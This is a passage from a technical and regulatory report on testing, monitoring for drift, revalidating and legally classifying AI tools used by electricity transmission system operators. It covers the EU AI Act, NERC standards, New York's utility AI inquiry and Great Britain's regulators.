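With 50 cases and a change in 5% of answers, the chance of detecting the change is 92%. The method works best when the model gives the same answer to the same input. If a language model varies its wording, the TSO would have to compare the actions it recommends or the tools it calls. The method detects a change only after it has happened, so it can't replace a contract that fixes the version. Tools whose vendors refuse such a contract belong in low-grade uses.

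### IEC 62443 and the European network code

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers group parts of a system with similar security needs into zones and control the links between zones, called conduits. An AI tool can easily be given its own zone, with a narrow conduit from the EMS. Other parts of the series cover how suppliers develop products and how companies manage patches.

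The series rates protection from security level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels describe resistance to attack, so a model at level 4 can still give bad advice. Retraining also does not fit well within patch management, which is designed for updates that repair known software without changing its purpose, because retraining can alter every answer the model gives.

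The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, has been in force since June 2024. Its duties phase in through successive risk assessments, which use the impact thresholds described earlier. The code has an advantage over the CIP standards' 15-minute test because it starts from the business process rather than the device, so it can cover a forecasting tool if the process the tool serves is important enough.

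The code's supply-chain controls cover suppliers' access to a company's systems, security updates over a product's lifetime and the right to audit how suppliers develop it. A TSO could use these controls to demand information about a model's training and updates. However, the code concerns cyber-attacks, so it does not cover a model that becomes unreliable because the grid has changed.

### When the grid moves away from the training data

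Drift is the gradual or sudden loss of accuracy that follows when live conditions stop resembling the training data. Suppose a demand model learned from years in which a region had 2,000 MW of rooftop solar, and it now has 5,000 MW. Rooftop panels supply homes directly, so the TSO sees them as lower demand. The model will forecast too much demand by roughly:

error ≈ (solar now − solar in the training data) × share of full output

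The error is 2,100 MW on a bright spring day, when panels run at 70% of full output. It falls to 300 MW under heavy cloud, when they run at 10%, and to zero at night. An operator who trusts the forecast will schedule too much generation on bright spring days, when lines are lightly loaded and voltage is already high.

In this case, the hour, temperature and cloud cover all lie within the range the model was trained on, and only their relationship to demand has changed. A monitor that checks only inputs would not detect this, so the TSO has to compare forecasts with actual demand, separately for sunny and cloudy days.

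A new line causes a different kind of drift. Suppose a fast approximation model has learned how power divides among three identical parallel lines. With 1,500 MW to carry, it puts 500 MW on each. Once an identical fourth line opens, each carries 375 MW of the same total, so the model overestimates the flow on the original three. It may also underestimate the flow on the lines that feed this route, because the stronger route draws power from elsewhere on the grid. A conventional power flow program gives correct results as soon as engineers add the line to its grid model, but the AI model needs retraining or at least new tests. The TSO knows the opening date months ahead, so it should do this work before the line opens.

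### What to monitor and when to act

The measures below suit a tool that forecasts congestion and proposes switching. The thresholds are invented, and a TSO would set its own from the trial results.

| Measure | What a change may mean | Revalidate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the approved range | New grid conditions or a faulty feed | Over 2% of hours in a month | The tool keeps proposing actions on such inputs |
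| Forecast error | Drift | Worse than the conventional forecast for two weeks | Error exceeds the reserve held to cover it |
| Proposals the gate rejects | A weaker model or wrong grid data | 10 of 200 in a month | A dangerous proposal passes the gate |
| Operator overrides | Poor plans, or habitual approval if overrides nearly stop | The rate doubles or halves | Operators find a hazard that no check covers |
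| Fallback use | Unreliable software or data | Three unplanned uses in a month | The fallback fails, so nothing backs up the tool |

The alarm threshold for monthly rejections should be high enough that chance rarely triggers it. If the gate normally rejects 2% of proposals, a month with 200 proposals will have four rejections on average. An alarm set at ten rejections would then sound by chance in 0.75% of months, or about once in 11 years. If the true rejection rate rose to 5%, the alarm would sound in slightly more than half of months. In practice, rejections cluster on congested days, so false alarms would be more frequent.

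A new model, a new transmission line or large solar park, a changed data feed, wider permissions, or a change to the safety gate should trigger revalidation even if no monitored measure has changed. The control room manager should be able to suspend the tool immediately without asking the vendor. Restarting it is less urgent and should require approval from the same people who approved the release.

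Cybersecurity monitoring does not detect model drift. CIP-010-5 requires companies to check their high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, and CIP-015-1 introduces baselines for normal network behaviour. Drift involves no unauthorised change, and the model's network traffic still looks the same.

A forecasting model that is retrained every week can't go through a three-month trial each time. For low-grade tools, a TSO could approve the retraining procedure once, along with an automatic test that each new version must pass and a limit on how far its forecasts may differ from the previous version's. These checks would be too weak for a tool that proposes switching, because a single unusual proposal can matter more than many ordinary ones.

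### An update that changes only the model version

The hypothetical switching tool described earlier passed 600 test cases as version 2.3. The vendor now offers version 2.4, retrained with data from another winter. The software, settings, data feeds, permissions, grid and gate are unchanged.

| Check | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source and fingerprint of the model file | Yes | The file is new |
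| All 600 cases, for safety, usefulness and speed | Yes | Any answer may have changed |
| Recent cases the vendor has not seen | Add them | Version 2.4 may have trained on the old ones |
| Missing and corrupted measurements | Yes | The response depends on the model |
| The gate's calculations | No | Confirm only that the gate can read the new output |
| Network access and permissions | Brief check | Nothing should have changed |
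| Shadow running | Two weeks instead of three months | The data connections have already proved reliable |
| Trial with operators | Only if many plans look different | Operators know the display, but perhaps not the plans |
| Rollback to version 2.3 | Yes, once | It has to work before release |

If version 2.4 passes all 600 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5%, the same as for version 2.3. Adding version 2.3's results to claim 1,200 passes and a bound of 0.25% would be wrong, because those results came from a different model. For the same reason, any formal proof about version 2.3 doesn't apply to version 2.4.

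The TSO can save effort by comparing the plans the two versions produce. If the plans are the same in 570 of the 600 cases, engineers can concentrate on the other 30. Version 2.4 may be better on average but worse in a situation where operators have learned to trust the tool, and such a change would appear among those 30 cases. CIP-010-5 might not require any of these performance tests, so the TSO's own release rule has to require them.

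### Incidents on record

No incident or near miss caused by an AI tool at a transmission system operator (TSO) appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few TSOs use such tools in live operation and most of the known tools only give advice. If a control-room operator followed bad advice, the incident report might record an operator error and not mention the software. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may reveal some cases in Europe.

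Conventional software provides the closest precedent. During the North American blackout of August 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm system failed without its operators noticing. At the regional coordinator, an analyst had switched off the state estimator's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgot to switch them back on. Neither failure would have shown up in an accuracy test. A monitor for an AI tool should therefore run on separate equipment from the tool and raise an alarm when answers stop arriving.

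TSOs can collect evidence before an accident happens, because each dangerous proposal that a gate or an operator stops is a near miss. Other companies could use a shared, anonymous record of these near misses to learn which failures to test for.

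## What European Union law requires

EU electricity law makes a TSO responsible for the security of its grid, whatever software it uses. From December 2027, the AI Act, which covers all sectors, will also give TSOs specific duties for AI tools classed as "high-risk".

### Security rules for any software

Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, the main rulebook mentioned earlier, is usually called the System Operation Guideline, although it is binding law. It regulates the state of the grid and leaves TSOs largely free to choose their tools.

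The required contingency analysis covers the loss of single elements and some simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as the loss of two circuits when a storm brings down the tower carrying them. If a loss might breach a limit, the transmission system operator has to prepare remedial actions, and activate them before the loss occurs if there would be no time afterwards.

If an operator accepts an AI tool's plan that leaves the grid unable to withstand the loss of one line, the TSO is in breach unless an exception applies, even if the tool passed every test and the vendor promised it was safe. A contract may let the TSO recover money from the vendor, but the TSO remains legally responsible for the grid.

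Under the guideline, TSOs should also choose remedial actions that are effective and economical, activate them as close to real time as the situation allows, and assess any effects on neighbouring grids with the TSOs that run them. An AI tool may find a cheaper action, but activating it close to real time leaves less time to check it. The N-1 rule does not apply during a switching sequence, so a gate that checks the grid against it after every step is stricter than the law.

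The guideline requires TSOs to keep their tools for monitoring, switching and security analysis available, reliable and redundant. TSOs must also have a continuity plan for the loss of critical tools and review every year whether their operational tools are still adequate. A TSO that replaced its contingency analysis with an AI model and kept no backup would struggle to show redundancy. But the guideline does not set an accuracy threshold for new software or require a trial before release.

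### Three questions under the AI Act

A grid tool is high-risk under the AI Act only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A relay that only follows rules written by people falls outside the definition. Software can qualify without machine learning, since a list of technologies added to the Act in 2026 includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation". The first version of GridOptions, which uses both search and optimisation, could therefore be an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude some machine learning that only speeds up established physical simulations. A neural network that approximates power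 flows might therefore fall outside the Act, even if its errors meant that nobody checked a dangerous outage.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI tool can be high-risk only if a critical entity uses it to supply electricity. Critical entities are organisations that a Member State has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive because they provide essential services. Operating a transmission grid is one of those services, so transmission system operators (TSOs) can expect to be designated. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the same tool falls outside the high-risk class at a company without this status. A TSO can require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents without telling the vendor whether it has been designated. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention designation, so a court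 could take a different view from the guidelines.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether an AI tool is a safety component depends mainly on whether the tool itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It must prevent or limit risks that would lead to physical harm to people or damage to property. McCann FitzGerald lists six qualifying functions, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm and supervising another system that has a safety function. Tools that only inform, support, organise or optimise do not qualify. An AI model that served as a runtime gate might well qualify.

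Human approval does not take a tool out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. The Commission also judges linked AI components as a whole, including AI agents that work together, so a TSO can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into a forecaster, a ranking model and a chatbot. The Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a tool that directly protects a grid does more than such tasks.

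### Which grid tools the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that accompanies the draft, includes these electricity tools:

| Tool | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection for decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
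| Warnings of impending outages | No | They are one precaution among several |
| Demand forecasts | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | There is no direct link to potential harm |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The Commission excludes imbalance forecasts because the harm they could cause would be indirect, even though it accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and disrupt supply.

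The Commission's exclusion of outage warnings is hard to reconcile with one of its road examples. The Commission excludes the warnings partly because they are not essential for safe operation, but it includes a tool that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, although that tool is not needed to manage the bridges. It compares the tool to an emergency button. Recital 55 of the Act supports the reasoning about bridges, since it describes safety components as parts that a system does not need to function.

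Perhaps the difference is that no other system would detect the overload on the bridge, whereas a grid also has contingency analysis and relays. If so, a TSO that replaced its conventional alarms with the AI warnings could move the tool into the high-risk class without changing its code.

None of these examples is a tool that recommends switching. The table below applies the draft to the four tools graded earlier. A regulator could interpret the draft differently.

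| Tool | Safety grade | Likely legal status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Low | Not high-risk | The Commission excludes it by name |
| Language assistant | Medium | Not high-risk | It only informs |
| Switching recommender | High | Uncertain | It relieves overloads, but often to save redispatch costs |
| Automatic voltage controller | Highest | High-risk | It acts on the grid, and its failure could damage equipment |

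The switching recommender's status under the AI Act is uncertain, so the Act might require very little before the tool is released, even though its errors could overload a region. This is a good reason for TSOs to keep their own grades.

### Two anomaly detectors in different classes

The Commission also gives an example of an anomaly detector that is not high-risk. Like the high-risk one, it looks for unusual patterns in grid operating data. Its results may guide future improvements, or an operator may check them. The Commission considers that it only enriches the decision-making process.

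Timing explains only part of the difference. Software that analyses last month's oscillations to improve equipment settings can't mislead anyone during an emergency the way a live alarm can. But the excluded example also covers anomalies that software finds during operation and passes to an operator.

The operator's check can't distinguish high-risk tools from others either. The high-risk detector also supports human decisions, and the Commission's general rule is that human involvement does not change a tool's purpose.

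A more promising explanation is that the classification depends on the decision the tool supports, since only the high-risk example mentions critical functions. On this reading, a live detector is high-risk if it informs decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it only flags a faulty meter. The exclusion of outage warnings is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because operators may respond to them by switching loads, which is a form of load distribution.

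The two examples are easier to reconcile if classification also depends on whether operators rely on the detector. Suppose operators must cut power exchanges with a neighbouring country whenever an AI detector reports growing oscillations, and no other alarm covers that danger. The detector would be high-risk, whereas one that only duplicated a conventional alarm would not be. This rule is sensible, but the Commission's high-risk example contains no such condition, so the two examples can be reconciled only by adding one to the draft. Until the Commission clarifies the point, it would be prudent to treat a live detector that informs stability decisions as high-risk.

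The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Florence School of Regulation expected the final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, only the draft appears to have been published. The final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

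### The new definition of a safety component

After the draft came out, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

Under the earlier definition, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The new definition keeps both criteria and specifies that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The provider, the organisation that develops the tool or has it developed, determines that purpose.

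Under two new paragraphs in Article 6, tools used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components, but a tool whose failure would endanger health and safety still is.

An AI voltage controller sold to reduce energy losses has no safety function under the new definition, because its purpose is efficiency. But if it kept voltage too high during a disturbance, generators might disconnect one after another, as they did in Spain. The controller could therefore still qualify as a safety component because of the consequences of its failure. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a similar example from the draft. Software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion, a fire or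 carbon monoxide.

The amendment leaves two points unclear. The limit to the exclusion mentions health and safety but not property, so the exclusion may or may not cover an optimiser that could wreck a transformer without hurting anyone. The definition also does not require a direct link between failure and harm, yet the Commission excludes imbalance forecasts because they lack one. Recital 55 does refer to direct risks, but a recital can only help interpret the articles, not override them.

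The legislators wanted to stop the high-risk class from becoming too broad, but they kept the rule that a system can count as high-risk if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. A transmission system operator (TSO) therefore can't rely on the word "optimisation" in a product description to show that a system falls outside the class.

### When the duties start

The new definition is already law, but it has little practical effect so far. The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

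A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. Developers who now start work on a grid tool must plan its risk management and testing without final standards.

A high-risk tool already in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully supplies a tool to one TSO in November 2027 can supply the same design to another in 2029 without extra requirements. Tools intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Some TSOs are state-owned and would need to establish whether the law treats them as public authorities.

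The exemption means TSOs do not have to stop using working systems abruptly, but it also gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged. A recital in the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose. Older tools never had such an assessment, so it is unclear whether routine retraining would end their exemption. A TSO should still retrain a model that no longer fits its grid, even if this brings the tool under the new duties.

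### What a high-risk tool needs

The Act's technical requirements call for evidence similar to much of what a careful TSO would collect anyway. The right-hand column gives examples of how a switching tool could meet these requirements.

| Requirement | Main content | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the tool's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance | No new violation in 600 congested situations |
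| Data (Article 10) | Use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Storms, planned outages and unfamiliar layouts in the test set |
| Documentation and records (Articles 11 and 12) | Keep a technical file and log events automatically | Inputs, model version, proposal and gate result for each case |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell users about accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | A warning that the tool ignores short-circuit currents |
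| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the tool, and make them aware of automation bias | An exercise with planted errors |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks | Results with missing and falsified measurements |

The duty to set thresholds before testing is the closest that EU law comes to a pre-release gate for AI. It addresses the lack of published pass marks noted earlier. But the Act sets no figures, so a provider could choose a lenient threshold and pass easily, at least until an authority questioned it.

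For tools that do not learn from data, the data rules cover only the data used to test them. A high-risk tool based on search and optimisation would still need representative test cases.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This is rather short for grid tools, because a fault that appears only under winter conditions could occur in January and go unnoticed until the following winter, when the earlier logs might be gone.

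Every company that provides or uses AI must support its staff's AI literacy, whether or not the tool is high-risk. It must take account of their training and the setting in which they use the tool. Since the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### Who assesses the tool

Providers of critical infrastructure tools check their own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, without needing an outside body's approval. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) outlines the remaining steps: a declaration of conformity, a CE mark and registration. High-risk systems are normally registered in an EU database, but critical infrastructure tools go into national registers.

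Self-assessment suits a field in which few outside bodies understand both AI and transmission grids, but it is a weak safety gate if the people who built the tool can approve it. A TSO could give the approval decision to its control room manager or a separate safety team, although the Act does not require it to.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, so a TSO that buys a high-risk tool and uses it is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and give them the necessary authority. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are suitable, and monitor the tool. If the tool presents a risk, the TSO must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. Before using the tool at work, the TSO must inform the affected staff and their representatives.

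A TSO that builds a high-risk tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer. Under the Act, a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes first use by the developer. The TSO must therefore write the technical file, assess conformity, monitor performance after release and organise oversight in the control room. The study of Austrian Power Grid suggests that existing structures can handle much of this work.

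A TSO can also become a provider without developing a model. Data Protection Report gives examples such as using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, substantially modifying a high-risk system, or putting the company's own brand on one. A TSO that connected a commercial language model to its EMS to manage emergency shutdowns would probably become a provider.

Such a TSO needs information from its suppliers. The amended Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that a supplier will give the provider of a high-risk system. If a TSO turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, that company must share technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The company does not have these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, so the TSO should check for that statement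 before signing. Breaching these cooperation duties can lead to fines.

A significant change after release can require a new conformity assessment. For a model that keeps learning, the provider can describe planned changes in the first assessment so that they don't each require a new one. A TSO could use this option for regular retraining and run the same acceptance tests on every version.

### Trials and incidents

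The Act allows TSOs to test a high-risk tool in real-world conditions, including in the control room, before its conformity assessment is complete, if a national authority has approved the test plan. Tests can last up to six months, with an extension of up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's output. Shadow running fits these conditions well. Advisory use fits less clearly, because an operator can disregard a recommendation but can't reverse a blackout that results from following one.

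Each Member State must also have at least one AI sandbox, under an authority's supervision, by 2 August 2027. A sandbox will be of limited use for switching tools unless it includes a realistic grid model.

After release, the provider must report serious incidents, within two days if they involve a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends within a day is serious but arguably not irreversible, though it would still be reportable if it caused deaths or serious damage to property. Near misses, such as a dangerous proposal that a runtime gate blocked, would normally not count because they did no harm.

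### Too broad or too narrow?

Eurelectric (2025), the association of the European electricity industry, wants the high-risk class limited to AI systems that directly affect safety in electricity supply. It argues that a broader definition would add paperwork without improving safety, and that documentation and logging could make some projects unprofitable and force companies to shut down useful algorithms.

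This is a fair concern for small tools. If a TSO abandoned a good demand forecast for a worse one because of the paperwork, the grid would be less secure. The argument is weaker for a tool that could cause a regional overload, because the TSO needs most of the same evidence to decide for itself whether to use the tool. Cost estimates for typical tools would help show where the burden becomes excessive.

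Eurelectric also asked the Commission whether a company that uses its own high-risk tool is both provider and deployer, and whether it must therefore assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under the Act's definitions, such a company appears to be both, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure tools from that assessment.

The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts the consumption of many customers. If one AI tool switched on 200,000 heat pumps of 3 kW each at the same moment, demand would jump by 600 MW, more than the first loss of generation in the 2025 blackout. Such a jump could disturb the grid even though no single heat pump is a safety component of it.

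The critics have the stronger case where indirect harm can spread quickly, and the draft's treatment of imbalance forecasts supports their concern. But classifying every forecast as high-risk would be excessive. A better test would consider both how much power a tool can influence and the grading factors described earlier.

In November 2025 ENTSO-E responded to a separate consultation, on the Commission's plans for AI and digitalisation in energy. It asked for AI safety standards designed for critical infrastructure, reference methods, certification and a common way to classify safety risks. It also wants AI to support operators without displacing their oversight, and simulators for training and validation. It took no position on how wide the high-risk class should be. The standards it requested could cover a switching recommender whatever its status under the AI Act, so they are a more practical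 way to address the gap than a long dispute over one legal term.

ENTSO-E also wants clear liability rules for AI in control rooms. The AI Act regulates tools before and during use but does not decide who pays for damage. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. EU product liability law now covers software, but the Florence School of Regulation explains that this law does not cover damage that a faulty AI tool causes to the electricity network. Such claims depend on national law, so two TSOs that have the same accident with the same tool could have different chances of compensation. Until that changes, TSOs have to settle liability in their contracts.

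### Grid data for testing

Good tests need records of real grid conditions, but the AI Act gives developers and researchers no right to obtain them. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed an amendment to the Electricity Market Regulation that would partly remedy this. TSOs and the operators of lower-voltage distribution grids would have to set up a voluntary framework for exchanging grid data. ENTSO-E and its counterpart for distribution, the EU DSO Entity, would jointly facilitate it.

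The Florence School of Regulation describes the proposal's aim as secure and controlled reuse of data for research and innovation in the public interest. This includes developing, testing and deploying new technology for grid operation. The proposal would not change the duties that apply to a tool under the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council must approve it before it becomes law.

The framework could be most useful for rare events. One TSO may have only a few records of severe voltage disturbances, while 40 TSOs together would have many more, from grids with different layouts. A developer could also test whether a model trained on one country's grid works on another's.

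A voluntary framework may not produce that collection, because companies have reasons to withhold the records most useful for testing. Detailed grid data can help an attacker, and data from a day when operations went badly may embarrass the TSO. ENTSO-E had asked for more, namely a mandatory European data space for electricity with lasting funding and near-real-time data.

Shared records also become weak test cases once developers have trained on them. TSOs could share most of their data for training and hold back some days, including a few of the worst, for testing.

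## Rules in North America and Great Britain

North America and Great Britain have no equivalent of the AI Act. Their binding rules, like the EU's System Operation Guideline, mainly cover the state of the grid and leave the choice of software largely to the operator.

### How a reliability standard becomes binding

NERC is a not-for-profit body that covers the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of Baja California in Mexico. In April 2024 it had over 100 reliability standards and more than 1,800 registered companies, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a filing to the US Department of Energy. Six regional entities help monitor and enforce compliance.

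A drafting team made up mostly of industry specialists writes a standard and publishes it for comment, and then the industry votes on it. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC, whose approval makes it binding in the United States. In Canada, provincial authorities make that decision. FERC can also reject a standard or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it does not write the text. The maximum US fine is more than $1 million per violation per day.

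The industry's work on data centres shows how long it takes to develop mandatory standards. NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024, published a white paper in July 2025 and issued an alert that September. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft passed its final industry ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). It would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above.

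The process took 28 months from task force to filing deadline, even though data centres had already amplified disturbances on the grid in Virginia and Texas. Work on a standard for AI in control rooms would begin without comparable incidents to justify it.

### Duties that apply to any software

NERC's operating standards don't mention AI, but several limit what an operator can do with it. In NERC's terms, a transmission operator runs a local part of the grid and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider area. Some companies do both.

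| Standard | Main duty | Consequence for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | Assess the grid in real time at least every 30 minutes, and act when a limit is exceeded | A failed or late model does not excuse a missed assessment |
| IRO-008 | The reliability coordinator must also assess its area at least every 30 minutes | A second organisation may notice the error, unless it uses the same tool or data |
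| TOP-010 | Have procedures for dealing with poor data and poor analysis, and an independent warning if the alarm software fails | The operator needs criteria for judging the tool's results if it uses them in the assessment |
| PER-003 | Staff real-time positions with certified operators | The tool cannot fill one of these positions |
| PER-005 | Train operators for their real-time tasks and verify that they can perform them | A tool that changes a task can require new training and a new check |

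A real-time assessment covers the grid as it is and as it would be after a contingency. NERC's definition lets companies use an outside service and prescribes no method of calculation, so a neural network could contribute to the assessment or, in principle, perform it. The assessment must reflect certain inputs where they apply, including demand, generation, outages, equipment ratings and known faults in protection systems. A model trained only on demand, generation and line status would fall short of the definition if a protection relay was out of service, because it could not take that into account.

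TOP-010 comes closest to a rule on software quality. It requires the transmission operator to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis used in real-time assessments, a way to show operators when that quality is poor, and a procedure for dealing with the problem. The standard sets no error rate. Its alarm requirement addresses the kind of failure the Ohio utility had in 2003.

### Thirty minutes to get back within a limit

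The strictest operating duty concerns interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs). Exceeding one could lead to instability, cascading outages or an uncontrolled break-up of the grid. Each IROL has a limit on how long the grid may exceed it, which can be at most 30 minutes.

That deadline affects how operators can use an AI recommendation. Suppose a group of lines has an IROL of 2,000 MW with 30 minutes allowed, and the flow exceeds it at 14:00. Redispatch would take 15 minutes, so operators have to start it by 14:15. If they want to try an AI tool's switching plan first, and the switching takes eight minutes, they must begin by 14:07. That leaves seven minutes for the tool's run, the gate's checks and the operator's decision. If the operator approves the plan at 14:12, even a good plan leaves too little time for redispatch should the switching fail.

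If the plan fails and the flow is still too high at 14:30, the transmission operator has broken TOP-001. The tool's test results might affect the penalty, but they would not change the operator's duty.

### Why an AI tool cannot be the operator

NERC defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time. PER-003 requires system operators to hold a valid NERC certificate for their role. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command from operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation is closer to such a discussion until an operator turns it into a command.

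These rules do not ban automatic control. Relays and generator controls already act without a certified person approving each step. But a company that let an AI tool direct the grid from an unstaffed control room would find it very hard to comply with PER-003.

NERC's 2024 filing suggests that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, at a time when utilities struggle to recruit. This could help with routine tasks, but in an emergency the operator might have to reject the tool's advice and find another solution, which takes a senior operator's experience. Certification offers some protection, but it shows only a minimum level of competence, so the company would still have to test whether its staff can manage without the tool. PER-005 gives the company a reason to do so, because the standard requires a new check of operators' abilities within six months if a real-time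 task changes.

### What NERC has published on AI

As of early December 2026, no mandatory NERC standard or FERC order appears to deal specifically with AI in real-time operation, and there is no obvious sign that one is being drafted. FERC's July order concerns AI data centres as consumers of electricity. The cybersecurity standards it approved in March protect computer systems but do not require testing of the advice those systems produce.

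NERC's optimistic April 2024 filing lists voltage control, congestion management, state estimation and restoration after a failure among the possible uses of AI, and suggests that AI could adapt protection settings that people now change by hand. NERC calls this a preliminary view based on public information, some of which was generated by AI. The filing concentrates on benefits because the Department of Energy's request for information asked about them, and it contains little about how to test any of these uses. Adaptive protection would need especially careful tests because a wrong relay setting can go unnoticed for a long time.

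In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It is not binding, so a company can depart from its advice without breaking a standard. The data centre rules also began with a white paper, but this one may not lead to a standard.

More recent advice comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a March 2026 talk from Texas RE, the regional entity for most of Texas. The talk describes AI as a moderate risk in Texas RE's regional assessment. It recommends checked data with clear owners, explainable models, human review of recommendations, and role-based access. It also advises companies to fit AI into NERC's existing standards instead of waiting for new ones.

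Dziho built two small models to teach the audience how machine learning works. One forecast hourly demand in Texas with an average error of 480 MW, without using weather data. The other predicted which buses on a 180-bus distribution grid had voltage problems. It was right in 38 of 45 test cases (84%) but missed five of the 21 buses that were at risk. Dziho did not intend this model for operation and points out that it was trained on a single snapshot of the grid, with no contingencies. Still, its results show how much depends on the acceptance criteria, which TOP-010 leaves to the company. A company that required 80% accuracy would accept the model, while one that set a separate limit on missed problems would probably reject it.

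NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, an industry project to develop common methods for assessing AI risk.

### New York asks utilities what they use

US states regulate many aspects of local utilities' service, and some have begun to ask utilities how they use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations. Officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

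The first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November, and utilities must then report twice a year. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The order only opens an inquiry, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls this an audit. No findings or recommendations appear to be public yet. The commission plans to use the results to decide what further regulation is needed.

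The commission's concerns include invented answers, biased algorithms, cyber-attacks, wrong settings and tools that stop working well when conditions change. Most known uses have little to do with real-time control. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and already has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. In their public replies, neither company described how it tests AI tools before release.

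An inventory is a sensible first step because a regulator can't judge safeguards on tools it doesn't know about. If several utilities list the same vendor's model, the commission could also spot a shared weakness. But a list of uses is weak evidence of safety, because a utility could report "outage prediction" without saying how often the model is wrong or whether anyone acts on it. The commission could learn more by asking for each tool's acceptance criteria, latest test results and fallback.

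The inquiry may also miss the most consequential decisions. The New York Independent System Operator, which FERC regulates, runs the state's transmission grid. An order addressed to utilities would probably cover Consolidated Edison's control room but not the system operator's tools. If a tool at either organization affected the other's limits, the state would see only part of the arrangement.

Connecticut may follow, as its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator in October to review utilities' use of AI, including each system's purpose, the degree of human oversight and the role of outside vendors. They said utilities were known to use AI but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

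### Who is responsible in Great Britain

In Great Britain, NESO, a public body, balances supply and demand and directs the flow of power. Separate companies own the transmission lines and substations and carry out most of the switching. Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses NESO and these companies and can penalise them for breaking their licence conditions.

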